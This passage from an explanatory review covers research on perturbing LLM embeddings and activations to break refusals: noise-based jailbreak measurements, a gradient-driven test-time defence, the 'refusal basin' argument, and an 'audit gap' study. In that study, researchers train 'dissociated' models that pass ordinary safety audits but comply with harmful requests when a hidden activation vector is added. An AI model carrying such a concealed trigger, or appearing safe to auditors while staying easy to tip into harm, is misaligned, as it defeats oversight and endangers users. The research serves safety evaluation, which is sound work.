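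Automatic measures of coherence help, but they also need checking. Gu and colleagues used perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average negative log-likelihood per token and is usually high for incoherent text. Without rescaling, their noise raised Llama 3.1's average perplexity from 886 to 623,489. With rescaling, the average was 702, so rescaled noise evidently damaged the text much less. But 886 is very high for ordinary answers, and Qwen2.5's average was 4. A few extreme values may dominate the Llama averages, which would make them a poor guide to the typical answer.

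### Whether small perturbations still end in refusal

In *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) give a more reassuring account. They argue that safety training creates a broad "refusal basin", in which most small perturbations still lead to a refusal, and that small isotropic noise cannot reach the regions where a model complies.

The argument is a side result of a defence that uses noise to find safer prompt embeddings. The defence makes *N* noisy copies of the embedding matrix *X*, generates an answer from each, and scores the answers with OpenAI's moderation service. If Φ(*X*) is the harmfulness score of the answer to *X*, the direction in which the score rises is approximately

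*g* = (1/*N*) Σ [(Φ(*X* + μ*Uᵢ*) − Φ(*X*)) / μ] *Uᵢ*

where each *Uᵢ* is an array of standard Gaussian noise and μ sets its size. The defence moves *X* a short way in the opposite direction and repeats this until the score falls below 0.1. Eight noisy copies per step were enough, and the nearest token to each altered embedding was always the original one.

On 2,000 adversarial prompts, the moderation service flagged 218 of Llama 3.1's answers without the defence and none with it. RESTA, which takes a vote over noisy embeddings, only reduced the number to 199. The defence searches for answers that the same service scores as safe, which makes the zero less impressive. For Gemma 3 1B, the defence reduced the number of flagged answers from 278 to 59.

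In earlier experiments, for which they give no figures, Saglam and Kalogerias reversed the search and failed to get meaningfully harmful answers. They take this as indirect evidence of a refusal basin, but they also mention a simpler explanation, that the search had no direction to follow. If every noisy copy leads to a refusal, all the scores are close to zero and their differences are mostly random. Eight draws without a harmful answer also can't rule out a harmful rate of 30% in the neighbourhood.

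Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*. They added random perturbations 6% as long as a typical activation to one middle layer. Gemma 2 2B then answered 1% of 100 prompts harmfully, and Llama 3.2 3B answered 5% harmfully. The table compares the four studies, using Llama models where possible.

| Study | Model | Where the noise goes | Size | Draws per prompt | Harmful answers |
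|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shahani and Scheutz | Llama 3.1 8B | Every layer | σ up to 0.0095 | 12 | 31% |
| Gu and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | One layer at a time | 100% of the activation's length | 1 per layer | 41% at the worst layer |
| Saglam and Kalogerias | Five models, 1B to 20B | Prompt embeddings | σ from 0.005 to 0.15 in the sensitivity tests | 1 to 32 per step in the same tests | No figures |
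| Jiang and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B | One middle layer | 6% of the activation's length | 1 | 5% |

These results are compatible. Gu and colleagues used noise vectors about 17 times as long, relative to the activation, as those Jiang and colleagues used, and applied noise again for every token. The σ values from the other two studies can't be compared on the same scale without knowing the lengths of the activations and embeddings. Noise added in every layer also accumulates. If 32 layers each added independent noise of the same length and later layers passed it on unchanged, the total would be √32, or about 5.7, times as long as the noise from one layer.

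Jiang and colleagues also used gradients to search for the most harmful perturbation of the same length, because random draws alone can't establish that a basin is wide in every direction. This perturbation produced harmful answers on 3% of prompts for Gemma, 9% for Llama and 48% for Qwen2.5 3B. The Gemma and Llama results fit a broad refusal basin. Many of Qwen2.5's refusals were close to failing, but the random perturbations revealed few of them, producing harmful answers on at most 12% of prompts for any model.

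### The audit gap

In that study, Jiang and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether two models can behave equally safely and still differ in how easily their refusals fail. They use the term "audit gap" for the difference between what an ordinary safety audit can certify and what an intervention reveals.

To construct an extreme case, they trained a "dissociated" version of each of the three models. This version refuses harmful requests in normal use but complies when a particular small vector is added to one middle layer. They then audited the original and dissociated versions in the same ways.

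| Share of harmful answers, original → dissociated | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests | 0% → 0% | 2% → 0% | 13% → 5% |
| Directed perturbation, 6% | 3% → 54% | 9% → 86% | 48% → 82% |
| Fixed harmful direction, 6% | 0% → 96% | 8% → 83% | 17% → 88% |

On direct requests, the dissociated models looked at least as safe as the originals. A classifier trained to distinguish refusals from compliant answers by their activations gave both versions almost identical scores. The difference appeared only when the researchers intervened. The gradient search in the second row had to find its own direction, so its result doesn't come from simply reusing the training vector. When fine-tuned on harmful examples, the dissociated models reached 80% compliance within five steps, while the originals needed 10 to 25.

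They also propose a Latent Vulnerability Score, which divides the fall in an answer's harmlessness score by the logarithm of one plus the perturbation's length. At the layer used in training, the dissociated models scored 2.5 to 3.1 times as high as the originals. A model that already gives harmful answers scores close to zero because its harmlessness score has little room to fall, so the Latent Vulnerability Score is useful only alongside the model's ordinary rate of harmful answers.

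Testing with isotropic noise would also have missed the difference. Random perturbations of the same length produced harmful answers on 0% of prompts for the dissociated Gemma and 1% for the dissociated Llama, slightly less than for the original models. Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so random noise would typically have to be almost three times as long as the activation to move it as far in the harmful direction as the 6% push does.

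A model that refuses every tested prompt, or keeps refusing under random noise, may therefore still be close to failing. But the dissociated models are artificial, and Jiang and colleagues don't claim that ordinary training produces them. In a survey of four released models trained to refuse, only Qwen2.5 7B showed a significant effect. A 6% push in the harmful direction made it comply on 16 of 60 prompts, compared with 8 for a random direction.

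The experiment also leaves open whether some test of outputs could tell the versions apart. The audit used only 15 jailbreak prompts. The dissociated Llama complied with five and the original with none, a difference that falls just short of significance (*p* = 0.06). When the researchers optimised the wording of 25 other harmful requests, the dissociated version complied with 52% and the original with 16%. A larger or more aggressive test of outputs could have distinguished at least that model from its original without access to its activations.
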